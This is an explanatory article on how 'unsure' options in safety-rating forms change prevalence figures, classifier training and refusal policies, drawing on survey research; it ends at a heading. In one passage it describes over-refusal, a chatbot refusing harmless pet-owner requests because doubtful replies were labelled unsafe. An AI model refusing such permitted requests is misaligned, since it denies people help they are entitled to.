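# What "unsure" and "don't know" options do to AI safety labels

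## How safety labels are made and what "unsure" can mean

A safety label is a recorded judgement that a prompt, an AI system's output or a whole conversation is safe, unsafe or something in between. Raters assign these labels. Many raters are paid workers who go through long runs of similar items, and others are large language models, called LLM judges. Developers count the labels to estimate how often a system misbehaves, and they train filters and chatbots on them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) apply survey research to machine learning in *Position* and point out that human labels enter at every stage of building a model, from initial training through fine-tuning to assessing the finished system.

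Most answer forms for this work are forced choice, meaning the rater must pick exactly one substantive answer and cannot decline. Some forms add an unsure option, an explicit answer such as "unsure", "don't know" or "hard to say". Eckman and colleagues say that many labelling tasks have no such option, and they mention as an exception the rating screen for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022. Much of the thinking about these options comes from opinion pollsters, who have argued about them for decades.

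### From a click to a refusal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common allergy tablet will keep a twenty-kilo dog quiet all night. The reply contains a dose range, a warning about overdose and a suggestion to ring a vet first. A rater reads the exchange and can label it only "safe" or "unsafe".

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, divide an item in a rating task into three parts: the output, the instructions for rating it and the set of response options. Adding an "unsure" button changes only the response options. Eckman and colleagues use a four-step account from survey research to describe how a rater reaches an answer. She has to understand the question, recall what is relevant, combine it into a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the options. Trouble at any of these steps can leave her unsure.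 For the dog reply, she has to notice that "quiet" probably means sedated, recall what she knows about the drug and the developer's rules, weigh the two, and decide whether the result is closer to "safe" or to "unsafe".

Her click becomes a label. Often several raters judge the same reply, and the developer combines their answers into one, for instance by majority vote. The developer then calculates prevalence, the share of items (or of individual ratings) that count as unsafe. If 40 replies out of 1,000 are labelled "unsafe", prevalence is 4%, and the dog reply can change it by a tenth of a percentage point. An "unsure" can't be included in this calculation until somebody chooses a recode rule, which turns it into a safe label, an unsafe label, a missing value or a fraction. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the ratings should choose the rule. A moderation team, for example,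 may want to filter everything that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, and raters who have to choose one answer may not settle such cases that way.

The developer may also use the label to train a safety classifier, a model that flags or blocks text or images. The developer treats the label as the right answer for the dog reply and adjusts the classifier to bring its output closer to that answer. This also changes how the classifier judges similar texts, such as other questions about sedating animals and perhaps some about sedating people. One wrong label among thousands rarely matters, but habitually labelling doubtful cases in one direction does.

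The last stage is the refusal policy, which is the pattern of requests a trained model declines or answers. Developers can shape it with safety labels directly, by training the chatbot on refusals to requests that raters marked unsafe, or indirectly, by lowering its reward in training whenever the classifier flags a reply. If the final label for the dog reply and others like it is "unsafe", the chatbot will tend to refuse owners who ask for help with an anxious pet on fireworks night. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. If the final label is "safe", the chatbot will also tend to answer a neighbour who asks because they are fed up with the barking.

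Safety labels are therefore used both to estimate prevalence and to train classifiers, two tasks that usually belong to different fields. Eckman and colleagues contrast surveys, which estimate a proportion in a population, with labelling projects, which look for patterns that predict the labels of unseen items. The same "unsure" may need a different recode rule for each use. A developer can reasonably leave replies labelled "unsure" out of a training set, but leaving them out of a prevalence count assumes that they are unsafe about as often as the rest.

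### What the rater may have meant

When a rater presses "unsure" instead of one of the other two buttons, the record holds only that word, which could reflect several quite different states of mind.

She may have clicked "unsure" because she doesn't know the pharmacology. The reply is ordinary pet advice if vets give that dose, but it could kill a dog if the dose is three times too high. She believes there is a right answer but doesn't know it. A vet could tell in seconds, so it makes sense to pass the item to someone better informed.

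The vet might press the same button for a different reason. He knows the dose is correct, but he finds "safe" defensible because most people who ask such a thing own the dog, and "unsafe" defensible because the same words would serve someone who does not. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy, meaning that one rater regards more than one answer to the same item as correct. They propose letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable. The ticked answers make up the rater's response set, which for the vet would include both "safe" and "unsafe" even if he had more expertise.

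Guerdan and colleagues trace indeterminacy to two sources, ambiguity and vagueness. Ambiguity is missing context. For example, the screen may leave out the earlier part of the conversation, in which the user mentioned that the dog was his own and was recovering from surgery. Vagueness is an incomplete definition of the property being judged. The developer's policy may forbid "help with harming animals" without making clear whether sedating a healthy dog for the owner's convenience counts as harm. Showing the rater more of the conversation resolves the ambiguity but not the vagueness, which requires a better policy.

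Raters sometimes click "unsure" for reasons that have little to do with the reply they are rating. Buyers of labels commonly include test items with known answers and keep only the workers who do well on them. A rater who leans towards "unsafe" but suspects a test may click "unsure" if she expects doubt to count against her less than a mistake, and her click then hides her view. She may also click "unsure" just to move on from her two-hundredth reply of the afternoon without reading it to the end, in which case she has neither a view nor any real doubt about it.

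Survey researchers faced the same problem long before anyone rated chatbots. In 1997 Jon Krosnick and Leandre Fabrigar listed five reasons, besides a lack of knowledge, why a respondent might answer "don't know". Respondents may have mixed views on a form that has no middle answer, or a neutral view on a form that has no neutral one. They may not understand the question. They may be unsure what the points on the scale mean, which in safety rating means being unsure where the policy draws the line. They may also be saving effort. The first two reasons should concern anyone who designs a rating form, because these respondents have an opinion and chose "don't know" because the form had no better option for it.

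Missing context and the fear of a wrong answer are not on that list, presumably because opinion polls seldom produce either. Respondents know their own opinions, and nobody grades their answers. Safety raters can face both problems, because they are often paid to judge an excerpt of someone else's conversation by someone else's standard.

### Skips, middle categories and ties

A rater can avoid both "safe" and "unsafe" in other ways, and analysts sometimes treat these as though they were all "unsure" answers.

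A rater skips an item by moving on without answering. A skip leaves no label, so unless the platform logs it, an analyst cannot tell a skipped item from one the rater never reached. This problem is worse in labelling than in polling, because a questionnaire ends when the questions run out, while Eckman and colleagues note that labellers often continue until they choose to stop. An "unsure" records that someone opened the item and did not settle on an answer.

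A middle category such as "needs caution" or "controversial" is a substantive answer because it describes the item. A rater who picks "needs caution" for the dog reply may be entirely confident that this is the right description, just as a film censor can be certain that a film belongs in the middle age band. In practice, when either the middle category or "unsure" is missing, raters may use the other in its place, whatever its wording. A rater who finds the reply moderately risky may press "unsure" if there is no middle category, and a rater who has no idea may choose the middle category if there is no "unsure" option, because it commits her to least.

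When a rater compares two outputs and picks the better one, the common options are win, tie and lose. A tie means that the outputs are equally good or equally bad, as with two harmless soup recipes or two sets of working bomb instructions. A rater who cannot work out which of two dosing answers is more dangerous has not judged them equal. But if "tie" is the only option that comes close to fitting, her doubt is recorded as a judgement that they are equal.

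Clear instructions can remove some of the confusion. Guerdan and colleagues describe a yes-or-no toxicity task in which the designers add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to select it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. They call such a task fully specified because every possible response set, meaning the set of answers a rater finds reasonable, now has its own option. "Maybe" then has one meaning for raters who follow the instruction. Raters who lack the facts or have not read the item need a separate option, or they will misuse "Maybe".

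### The rater's own view or a written rule

What "unsure" means also depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) separates descriptive annotation, which collects raters' own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one belief that the dataset's makers have written into guidelines. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.) The paper's descriptive prompt for hate speech is "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", with an instruction to disregard what other people might think. Its prescriptive prompt is "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to the criteria and an instruction to disregard one's own feelings. For the dog reply, a descriptive prompt might be about whether the rater is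 comfortable with a chatbot giving this answer, and a prescriptive prompt about whether the answer breaks the developer's rule on cruelty to animals.

Under a descriptive prompt, the rater is the only authority on her own view, so no expert can overrule her and a more detailed policy is irrelevant. If she is torn, or has never thought about sedating pets, "unsure" is a correct and complete answer. A project meant to find out what the public finds acceptable loses information if it makes her choose another answer.

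A prescriptive prompt is based on the assumption that the answer does not depend on the rater. "Unsure" is then closer to a report of a problem: the rater has not understood the rule, the rule does not cover the case, or the screen omits a fact needed to apply it. Röttger and colleagues interpret disagreement between raters in much the same way. In descriptive work, disagreement may reflect a real difference in belief or an error, and without an agreed true label it is hard to tell which. In prescriptive work, it is a sign that something needs fixing, because either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. "Unsure" has a practical advantage over disagreement for detecting these problems, because it takes only one rater.

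Developers can only approximate guidelines that decide every case, even if they write hundreds of pages. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages of rules for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower passed on in 2021. Where the guidelines have a gap, raters use their own judgement. If they are forced to choose a label, a prescriptive task becomes a descriptive one in the hard cases, and the data doesn't show where this happened.

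Many projects never decide which of the two they want. Röttger and colleagues say a 2017 hate-speech dataset fits neither, since its raters worked from a brief definition that included subjective criteria such as the writer's perceived intent. If those raters had been given an "unsure" option, nobody could tell afterwards whether a rater chose it because they were torn or because the definition was flawed. The instructions for released safety datasets that do record such answers need the same scrutiny.

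### Invented answers or avoided effort

A developer's decision to remove the "unsure" button should depend on what the people who press it would do without it. Survey research has two competing accounts of this.

The older one comes from the American political scientist Philip Converse, who studied how voters answered the same policy questions in repeated interviews over four years. Their answers changed so much, and with so little pattern, that he concluded many of them had no opinion and made one up because an interviewer asked for it. He called these unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*. The most extreme version of his model divides people into those whose opinion on an issue never changes and those who answer as if they were tossing a coin. One answer is not enough to tell which kind of person gave it. Even when a yes-or-no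 question is asked three times, about a quarter of the coin-tossers will give the same answer each time by chance.

On Converse's account, an unsure option lets raters without a view avoid choosing between "safe" and "unsafe". Without that option, they still choose a label, more or less at random. The developer gets more "safe" and "unsafe" labels, but the extra ones would change if the same raters saw the same items a month later, and they bear little relation to what the replies contain. Raters who do hold a view give the same answers with or without the option.

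*Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (Krosnick, 1991) proposed that when a question demands substantial mental effort, some respondents give a merely satisfactory answer, which Krosnick called satisficing. They may search their memory incompletely and weigh what they find with a bias, or they may skip both steps. Satisficing is more likely when the task is harder and when the respondent is less able or less motivated. On this account, people who could have reached a view choose an unsure option instead because it looks like a respectable answer and takes no effort, especially on difficult items and late in a dull session.

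On this account, removing the option leads many of these raters to do the thinking. The extra labels should then be about as stable as the others and as closely tied to the content of the replies. Krosnick and Fabrigar therefore concluded in 1997 that leaving out "no opinion" options would bring out more real attitudes than false ones. But removing the option doesn't change the difficulty of the item or the rater's ability and motivation. A rater who wants to save effort can still take the first answer that seems acceptable, or press "safe" every time, which will seldom look wrong in a batch of mostly harmless replies.

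Under both accounts, removing the "unsure" button should produce more "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so an increase doesn't show which account is right. The accounts differ on the quality of the additional labels. Survey researchers have looked for this difference with split-ballot experiments, which show different versions of a question to random halves of a sample.

Converse and Krosnick were not writing about safety raters, and their ideas do not apply to them equally well. Non-attitudes fit descriptive rating, where a person may have no view on what a chatbot should tell dog owners. Raters applying a written rule don't need a personal view, so the nearest equivalent is a rater who guesses because they lack the facts or find no rule that applies. Satisficing applies more directly. Raters paid per item gain from speed in a way that poll respondents do not, though they can lose the work if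 a buyer catches them. For LLM judges, both ideas are analogies at best, because they explain what people do when they lack an opinion or the will to form one, and a model may choose "unsure" for reasons that have no human counterpart.

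## The arithmetic of a third answer

Whatever raters mean by "unsure", the choice of recode rule can nearly double the measured rate of misbehaviour.

Suppose a developer takes 2,000 of its chatbot's replies, splits them at random into two halves and has one rater judge each reply. Raters of the first half must choose "safe" or "unsafe", and they label 240 of the 1,000 replies "unsafe" (24%). Raters of the second half can also choose "unsure". They label 180 replies "unsafe" (18%), 670 "safe" (67%) and 150 "unsure" (15%).

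### Four rules, four results

If the developer counts "unsure" as safe, prevalence in the second half is 18%. If it drops the unsure answers, 180 of the remaining 850 labels are unsafe, or 21.2%. Counting each "unsure" as half an unsafe label adds 75 to the 180 and gives 25.5%, and counting each as unsafe gives 33%. None of these matches the 24% from forced choice.

Each rule suits some purpose. A team that sends every doubtful reply to a specialist will want the 33%, because that is the share the specialist has to review. Someone who wants to know how often raters were willing to call a reply unsafe will want the 18%. Problems arise when a developer publishes a percentage without the rule, especially if readers then compare it with another. Suppose a second chatbot gets 22% "unsafe", 73% "safe" and 5% "unsure" on the same form.

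| How the developer counts "unsure" | First chatbot, % unsafe | Second chatbot, % unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| As safe | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Dropped | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| As half unsafe | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| As unsafe | 33.0 | 27.0 |

The first chatbot looks safer under the top two rules and the second under the bottom two, so the developer could truthfully report either as safer. A chatbot's highest and lowest figures always differ by its share of unsure answers, here 15 points and 5 points. If only 1% of a dataset's answers are "unsure", the choice of rule hardly matters unless the chatbots' figures are very close.

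### What the unsure raters would have said

The developer can use the forced-choice half of the experiment to estimate how the unsure raters would have answered without the button. Let q be the share of them who would have clicked "unsafe". If the two halves are otherwise alike, 18 + 15 × q = 24, so q is 0.4. By this estimate, 60 of the 150 would have clicked "unsafe" and 90 "safe".

This calculation requires the replies and raters in the two halves to be comparable, and random assignment makes them so, apart from chance differences. It also assumes that the button affects only the people who press it, which random assignment can't guarantee. Some raters may become more lenient about borderline replies once they know they can decline the hardest ones. Suppose 30 of the 670 "safe" labels came from raters who would have said "unsafe" under forced choice. Then the unsure raters account for only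 30 of the extra 60 unsafe labels, and q is 20%. The totals in both halves are unchanged, so the developer can't use them to tell whether this shift happened. It could ask unsure raters for a best guess right after they press the button, but people who have just declared doubt may guess differently from how they would have answered under forced choice.

Even with 1,000 ratings in each half, chance leaves the estimate of q very imprecise. The 6-point difference between 24% and 18% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points. Dividing both numbers by 0.15 gives an estimate for q of 40%, with a range from roughly 16% to 64%. That range includes both the 50% expected from Converse's coin-tossers and the 21% split among raters with firm answers. Narrowing the range to 5 points either side of the estimate would take about 22,500 ratings in each half.

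Even an exact value of q would measure only what raters click. The developer could not conclude from it that 40% of the doubtful replies are unsafe, because a rater who doesn't know enough pharmacology to judge a dose still doesn't know enough when she has to choose.

### When dropping is harmless

Researchers in other fields often drop incomplete records. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a count by Abrevaya and Donald in which nearly 40% of papers in top economics journals reported missing data, and about 70% of those papers dropped observations because of it.

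For the chatbot, dropping the unsure answers gives the forced-choice result if 21.2% of the unsure raters would have said "unsafe", the same share as among the other raters. Otherwise, the error is the unsure share multiplied by the difference between the two groups' "unsafe" rates. If q is 40%, the error is 0.15 × (21.2 − 40), and the developer reports a figure 2.8 points too low.

Statisticians call the favourable case "missing at random", meaning that whether an answer is missing has nothing to do with what the answer would have been. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It seems especially doubtful for safety labels, because labellers are rarely unsure about plainly harmless replies such as a soup recipe, so the replies they mark "unsure" are probably closer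 than the rest to the line between safe and unsafe. In a batch of mostly harmless replies, that makes them more often unsafe than average, and dropping them makes the chatbot look safer than it is. In a batch of replies to deliberate attacks, where perhaps 80% are plainly unsafe, the same doubtful replies would be less often unsafe than average, and dropping them would make the chatbot look less safe than it is.

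The loss of precision is small by comparison. Going from 1,000 usable ratings to 850 widens the 95% margin of error around 21.2% from about 2.5 points to 2.7. The developer can restore the original margin by collecting 1,176 ratings instead of 1,000, but extra ratings don't reduce the 2.8-point error from the wrong assumption.

### Bounds that need no assumption

A developer who refuses to guess how the unsure raters would have answered can still put bounds on prevalence. It is 18% if none of them would have said "unsafe" and 33% if all of them would have. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, give the general formula for these worst-case bounds. The lower bound is the average among the people who answered times their share of the sample, plus the share who did not answer times the lowest value their answers could have. The upper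 bound uses the highest value instead. Here the first term is 21.2% × 85%, or 18%, and the second is 15% times 0 or 1. The same reasoning applies to longer scales, as Chen and his co-authors set out. If harm scores run from 1 to 5 and 15% are missing, the bounds on the average score are 0.6 of a point apart.

Horowitz and Manski tried this on an American survey with an intended sample of 6,812 people, to estimate how many had jobs in 1991. Of the 5,556 who gave their employment status, 78% were employed. The other 18.4% of the sample were missing, so the true rate could lie anywhere from 63.6% to about 82%. Sampling error could shift either end by only a little over a percentage point. The weights supplied with the survey data, which are meant to correct for missing people, gave a rate of 79.6%, which implies that about 87% of the missing people had jobs. Yet MaCurdy, Gritz and Mroz had found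 in 1994 that people who dropped out of the survey had been employed less often than those who stayed.

A recode rule rests on the same kind of hidden assumption. Dropping the "unsure" answers amounts to assuming that 21.2% of the unsure raters would have chosen "unsafe", and counting each as half amounts to assuming that 50% would have. Any rule that gives each "unsure" a value between 0 and 1 produces a figure between 18% and 33%, so a figure within those bounds is no evidence that the rule is right. Weighting can do worse and produce a figure outside them. Suppose long replies attract more "unsure" answers, mainly because of long replies about drug doses, and the developer gives the remaining long replies extra weight to compensate. If it uses those weights to calculate prevalence among recipes, where nobody was unsure and the prevalence is already known exactly, long recipes count for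 too much and the result will usually be wrong.

Collecting more ratings does not close the gap between the bounds. Manski calls this an identification problem, the economists' term for a problem that would persist even with an unlimited sample. If we allow for sampling error as in the employment example, the chatbot's range is about 15.3% to 36.3% with 1,000 ratings and 17.7% to 33.3% with 100,000. It can never be narrower than 18% to 33%, because 15% of the new ratings are also unsure.

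Whether such wide ranges are useful depends on the decision. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran, with Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, used bounds of this kind to examine the effect of refusals on the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour. By 1977, as Manski recounts, Cochran considered the possible errors they produced too large to be helpful. But if the developer's policy is to release a chatbot with fewer than 40% unsafe replies on this difficult test set, the bounds are enough to decide, whichever recode rule is used. If the limit is 20%, they aren't enough, and a single figure of 18% or 21.2% would hide the fact that the decision rested on a guess.

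Sometimes a developer must publish one number anyway. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, suggest judging an election poll by its largest possible error from sampling and nonresponse combined, measured as the square root of the maximum mean squared error. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows that a midpoint estimate does best on this measure when the pollster knows nothing about the people who did not respond. For the chatbot, the midpoint of the bounds is 25.5%, the same as counting each "unsure" as half. Leaving sampling error aside, that figure can be wrong by at most 7.5 points, compared with 11.8 for dropping the "unsure" answers and 15 for counting them all the same way. The midpoint is therefore the most cautious choice, but not necessarily the most likely value.

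### Narrowing the bounds

The developer can narrow the range with some knowledge of the doubtful cases. If a specialist's review made it reasonable to believe that between 20% and 60% of the unsure answers would have been "unsafe", the range would shrink to between 21% and 27%. But readers would then have to accept the specialist's bounds. The more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusion, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

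Asking raters why they are unsure is an easier way to narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies the idea to HIV prevalence in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved house. If those reasons are unrelated to a person's HIV status, the analyst can treat that group as missing at random and keep the worst-case treatment for the others. Suppose 50 of the 150 unsure raters report that the reply failed to load. The developer can leave those 50 out, since a loading fault is presumably unrelated to safety. The bounds become 180 and 280 out of 950, or 18.9% and 29.5%. This works only if the button records the reason and the reason is unrelated to the content. "I ran out of time" might not qualify if dangerous replies tend to be long.

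Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong instead use a large language model to narrow the range. In their setting, some customers leave no rating after a support chat, and the model reads every transcript and gives it a score. The score need not predict the missing rating accurately, but the method assumes that, among customers who would have given the same rating, the score is unrelated to who left one. In partly simulated tests built on real customer-service dialogues, the ranges were about 89% narrower than without the scores. A reduction of that size would shrink the chatbot's 15-point range to less than two points. But safety labelling may well break the method's assumption. Even among replies that would all end up with the same label, a muddled explanation of a dose can both make a rater press "unsure" and change the model's score.

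### How a vote can flip

Suppose five raters judge the reply about sedating a dog, and the developer keeps only the winning label. Two say "unsafe", one says "safe" and two say "unsure". If the developer sets the "unsure" ratings aside, "unsafe" wins two to one. Without the "unsure" button, both doubtful raters might have chosen "safe", which would then have won three to two even though the other three raters voted the same way.

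"Safe" wins only if both doubtful raters choose it, because one more "unsafe" vote would make a majority of three. If each had a 40% chance of choosing "unsafe", independently of the other, both would choose "safe" 36% of the time. If a developer counts "unsure" as a third answer, it ties with "unsafe" at two votes each, and the developer needs another rule to break the tie.

Under forced choice with majority voting, the prevalence figure also depends on how many raters label each reply. Suppose that in every 1,000 replies, the same 150 are doubtful to everyone, and all raters agree that 180 of the other 850 are unsafe. Suppose also that a rater who must choose has a 40% chance of calling a doubtful reply "unsafe". With one rater per reply, about 60 of the 150 will be labeled "unsafe", for a prevalence of 24%. With a majority vote of five raters, about 48 will be, for a prevalence of 22.8%.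 With 51 raters, the number falls to about 11 and prevalence to 19.1%. Adding raters makes each label more repeatable, but it also moves the result close to the 18% that comes from counting every "unsure" as safe. The majority label doesn't show that about two in five raters would call each doubtful reply unsafe.

### From reasonable answers to clicks

Worst-case bounds treat "unsure" as a missing answer. This suits a rater who does not know whether a dose is safe, but it suits the vet less well, because he has judged the question and finds both answers defensible. Guerdan and colleagues model his case by starting with the response set, which contains every answer he finds defensible, and then modelling how he chooses which option to click.

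On a yes-or-no question about whether a reply is toxic, a rater's response set can be "yes" alone, "no" alone or both. In the worked item, 20% of raters hold "yes" alone, 50% hold "no" alone and 30% hold both. Under forced choice, raters in the last group have to pick one. The model describes how they do so with a translation matrix, a table giving the probability of each click for each response set. If they are equally likely to go either way, it looks like this:

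| | "Yes" alone | "No" alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clicks "no" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each row by the shares of raters gives the forced-choice result. "Yes" gets 20% plus half of 30%, which is 35%, and "no" gets the other 65%. If the form instead lets raters tick every reasonable answer, the 30% tick both, so "yes" gets 20% plus 30%, which is 50%, and "no" gets 50% plus 30%, which is 80%. The total is 130% because 30% of raters ticked both answers.

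The response-set figure for "yes" cannot be lower than the forced-choice figure. Forced choice gives a + f × b and response sets give a + b, where a is the share of raters who hold only "yes", b is the share who hold both answers, and f is the fraction of that second group who click "yes" when they have to choose. Since f is at most 1, f × b cannot exceed b. The two figures are equal only if nobody holds both answers or everyone who does clicks "yes". This assumes that raters click only answers they find reasonable and hold the same response sets on both forms.

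The rise from 35% to 50% therefore comes from the counting method and does not prove that forced choice missed some toxicity. The share for "no" also rises, from 65% to 80%, and that doesn't mean the reply became more harmless. Forced choice measures how many raters choose an answer, while response sets measure how many would accept it. A moderation team that filters out any reply that could reasonably be read as toxic needs the second measure. In Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic. By that standard, the worked item is toxic on its response sets (50%) but not on its forced-choice ratings (35%).

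The fraction f describes the raters, not the reply. If 90% of the torn raters click "yes", perhaps because their employer has told them to be careful, the forced-choice figure is 47%. In a more lenient team, where 10% of them do, it is 23%. The response-set figure is 50% in both. The paper tested several LLM judges and found that they differ in the same way. Its model assumes that the translation probabilities for any one item are the same for all raters, which the paper acknowledges may not hold in practice. If it doesn't, one team's result would be a poor guide to how another team would click, even if both found the same answers reasonable.

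Raters who can tick several answers have more to consider, so they can overlook more. The full version of the model also accounts for such errors, using a second matrix that gives the probability that a rater reports a different response set from the one she would give on careful reading. If a tenth of the raters who should tick both answers overlook the case for "yes" and tick only "no", the response-set figure drops from 50% to 47%.

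### Why "maybe" needs an instruction

In general, a developer can't calculate the response sets from forced-choice labels, even with many of them. Suppose torn raters still split evenly and the developer sees 35% "yes" and 65% "no". These numbers could come from the worked item, where 50% of raters find "yes" reasonable. They could also come from an item where 35% find only "yes" reasonable and 65% find only "no" reasonable, which makes the share who find "yes" reasonable 35%. Or they could come from an item where 30% find only "no" reasonable and 70% find both answers reasonable, which makes that share 70%. If the developer doesn't know how torn raters split, the share could be as high as 100%.

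Guerdan and his co-authors prove a theorem about when the calculation works. They assume that raters make no errors, that each answer on the form can be a response set by itself, and that the translation probabilities are the same for every rater. Under these assumptions, the forced-choice results determine the shares of the response sets if and only if the task is fully specified, with an option for every possible response set. The proof is essentially a count of equations and unknowns. Two options supply two equations, which cannot determine the shares of three response sets. Adding a "maybe" option for raters who hold both answers gives three equations for the three shares, and each column of the translation matrix then has a single 1, in a different row from the others. The developer can therefore read the share of each response set directly from the share of raters who chose the matching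 option.

The matrix takes this form only if raters always choose "maybe" when they find both answers reasonable, so just adding "maybe" to the screen is not enough. Suppose the form offers it without any instruction, and of the 30% who hold both answers, three in five choose "maybe" while the rest split evenly between "yes" and "no". The results are 26% "yes", 56% "no" and 18% "maybe". A developer who takes them at face value concludes that 18% of raters found both answers reasonable, when 30% did. Someone who knew the three-in-five figure could correct the estimate, but it can't be worked out from these results alone.

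For existing data, the paper recommends collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset of items. In the worked item, 15 of the 65 points for "no", or about 23%, come from raters who also found "yes" reasonable. After estimating that proportion on the subset, the developer can correct the other labels by adding 23% of the "no" share to the "yes" share, which brings "yes" from 35% back to 50%. This assumes that the proportion is similar across items, which may not be true if the subset contains easier cases than the rest. The paper handles Civil Comments in much the same way, treating "no" and "unsure" as a single option and varying the proportion of raters choosing it who might also have accepted "toxic".

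Without an instruction, an "unsure" button has the same weakness as "maybe", because some raters who find both answers reasonable will press it and others will pick a side. Raters who lack a fact, cannot follow the policy or have not read the reply will also press it, and the model has no response set for them. Once they have the fact or read the reply, they may hold a definite view or find both answers reasonable.

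If the 15% of raters who clicked "unsure" in the chatbot example all find both answers reasonable, and everyone else finds only one reasonable, then exactly 33% accept "unsafe" as an answer and 18% accept nothing else. These figures, which earlier looked like the two ends of a range of ignorance, are then precise measurements of different things. But if only 5% find both answers reasonable and the other 10% lack information, the share who would accept "unsafe" is between 23% and 33%, depending on what the 10% would think if they knew more. Both cases produce the same 150 clicks on "unsure", but separate buttons for the two kinds of doubt would distinguish them.

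## Survey experiments that add or remove the option

Pollsters have run split-ballot experiments on "don't know" options since the 1970s, mostly on political opinions. More people give an answer when the option is left out. These extra answers should pull the overall result towards an even split if Converse is right about them, but leave the balance roughly unchanged if Krosnick is.

### Interviews around 1990

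Many survey organisations leave the option out because of *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), by Jon Krosnick and twelve colleagues. They analysed nine experiments from three household surveys that interviewers conducted around 1990, in person or by telephone.

One survey was a 1989 election panel whose members gave their opinions twice. When the form included a "no opinion" option, 12.5% of respondents gave no opinion on which party they identified with, compared with 1.0% when it didn't. The group without the option was no less consistent between interviews, as it should have been if the extra 11.5% were inventing a party loyalty on the spot and so changing their answers more often than other people. The team also simulated random answers from those people, and the real data did not show the loss of consistency that random answers would have caused.

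The strength of this evidence depends on how much guessing would lower consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 90% of people with a real view repeat their answer at the second interview, while people who guess at random repeat theirs half the time. If guessers make up 11.5% of the sample, overall consistency falls from 90% to 85.4%. With 300 people on each form, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so an analyst could easily miss it on a single question. Pooling several questions makes a miss less likely. But if only a third of the extra respondents were guessing, the fall would be 1.5 points, and detecting it would take a very large panel.

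Another survey held a mock referendum on a programme to deal with oil spills and gave some respondents the option of saying they would not vote. People who answered in secret chose this option more often than people who gave their answer to the interviewer. Krosnick and his colleagues interpreted this as satisficing, since people have little reason to make an effort over an answer that no one will see. The result also fits Converse's account, if people without a view are embarrassed to admit it to an interviewer. Safety raters usually work alone at a screen, which is closer to the secret ballot, so on either account they should choose "unsure" fairly readily.

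Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, examined how people who chose "would not vote" would have voted without that option. Contingent valuation puts a price on things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline, by asking people whether they would pay a given amount for them. In a survey about the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the researchers counted "would not vote" as a vote against the programme. The split between "for" and "against" and the estimate of what people were willing to pay were then no different from those on the form without the option.

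This suggests that most of the non-voters would have voted against the programme if they had had to choose. If they had chosen at random, they would have split evenly. Voting "against" is a default for someone who can't decide whether to spend money, because it leaves things as they are. Unsure safety raters may have defaults too, such as "safe" in a batch where nearly everything is harmless, or "unsafe" if their instructions stress caution. In that case the raters are in effect applying their own recode rule, and the developer who removed the button doesn't know which one.

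The 2002 paper's most direct evidence for satisficing is that respondents chose "no opinion" more often on questions asked later in the interview, since people presumably don't lose their opinions within an hour. Respondents who reported making little effort also chose it more often, but they may have made little effort because they had no opinion. The least educated respondents chose it most often, which is expected whether they were satisficing or had no opinion. If tiredness causes the order effect, the effect should be stronger in safety rating, where a single job can involve hundreds of items of the same kind.

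### Eight policy questions online

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the experiment online, where most polling now takes place. In late 2022 they recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies on topics such as abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax. A random half of the participants also saw a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions.

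Participants who had no "don't know" option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%). The half who had the option chose it or skipped on 2,868 of 19,240 questions (15%). This share was lowest for familiar issues, at about 6% for the minimum wage, and reached 20% for a cut in capital gains tax and 38.5% for the estate tax. Near the end, participants answered three of the questions again, with the option added if they had lacked it before and removed if they had had it. One participant who first chose "don't know" on the estate tax wrote to the researchers that the second answer, given without that option, was "forced and therefore invalid", although the participant could have skipped the question. A safety platform that allows skipping but has no "unsure" button may therefore record hardly any skips even if its raters are often unsure.

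The effect on the results depends on whether the percentages include participants who gave no opinion. Average support for the policies was 67.3% of all participants without the option and 58.8% with it. Among participants who gave an opinion, the balance moved only about one point further from an even split, which could be due to chance.

The two figures differ because they have different denominators. Suppose 67 of 100 people support a policy and 33 oppose it, and then ten supporters and five opponents switch to "don't know". Support drops to 57 out of 100, but the remaining supporters are still 67% of the 85 people who gave an opinion. A policy can lose its majority this way without anyone being persuaded of anything. For example, most participants supported repealing the estate tax when they weren't offered the option, but "don't know" was the most common answer when they were.

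In safety rating, dividing the number of "unsafe" ratings by all answers counts "unsure" as safe, while dividing by only the firm answers drops it. The survey result gives some support for dropping it, since the balance among people with an opinion hardly changed. But that result is an average over eight questions, and the balance shifted more in some groups.

### How many people were guessing

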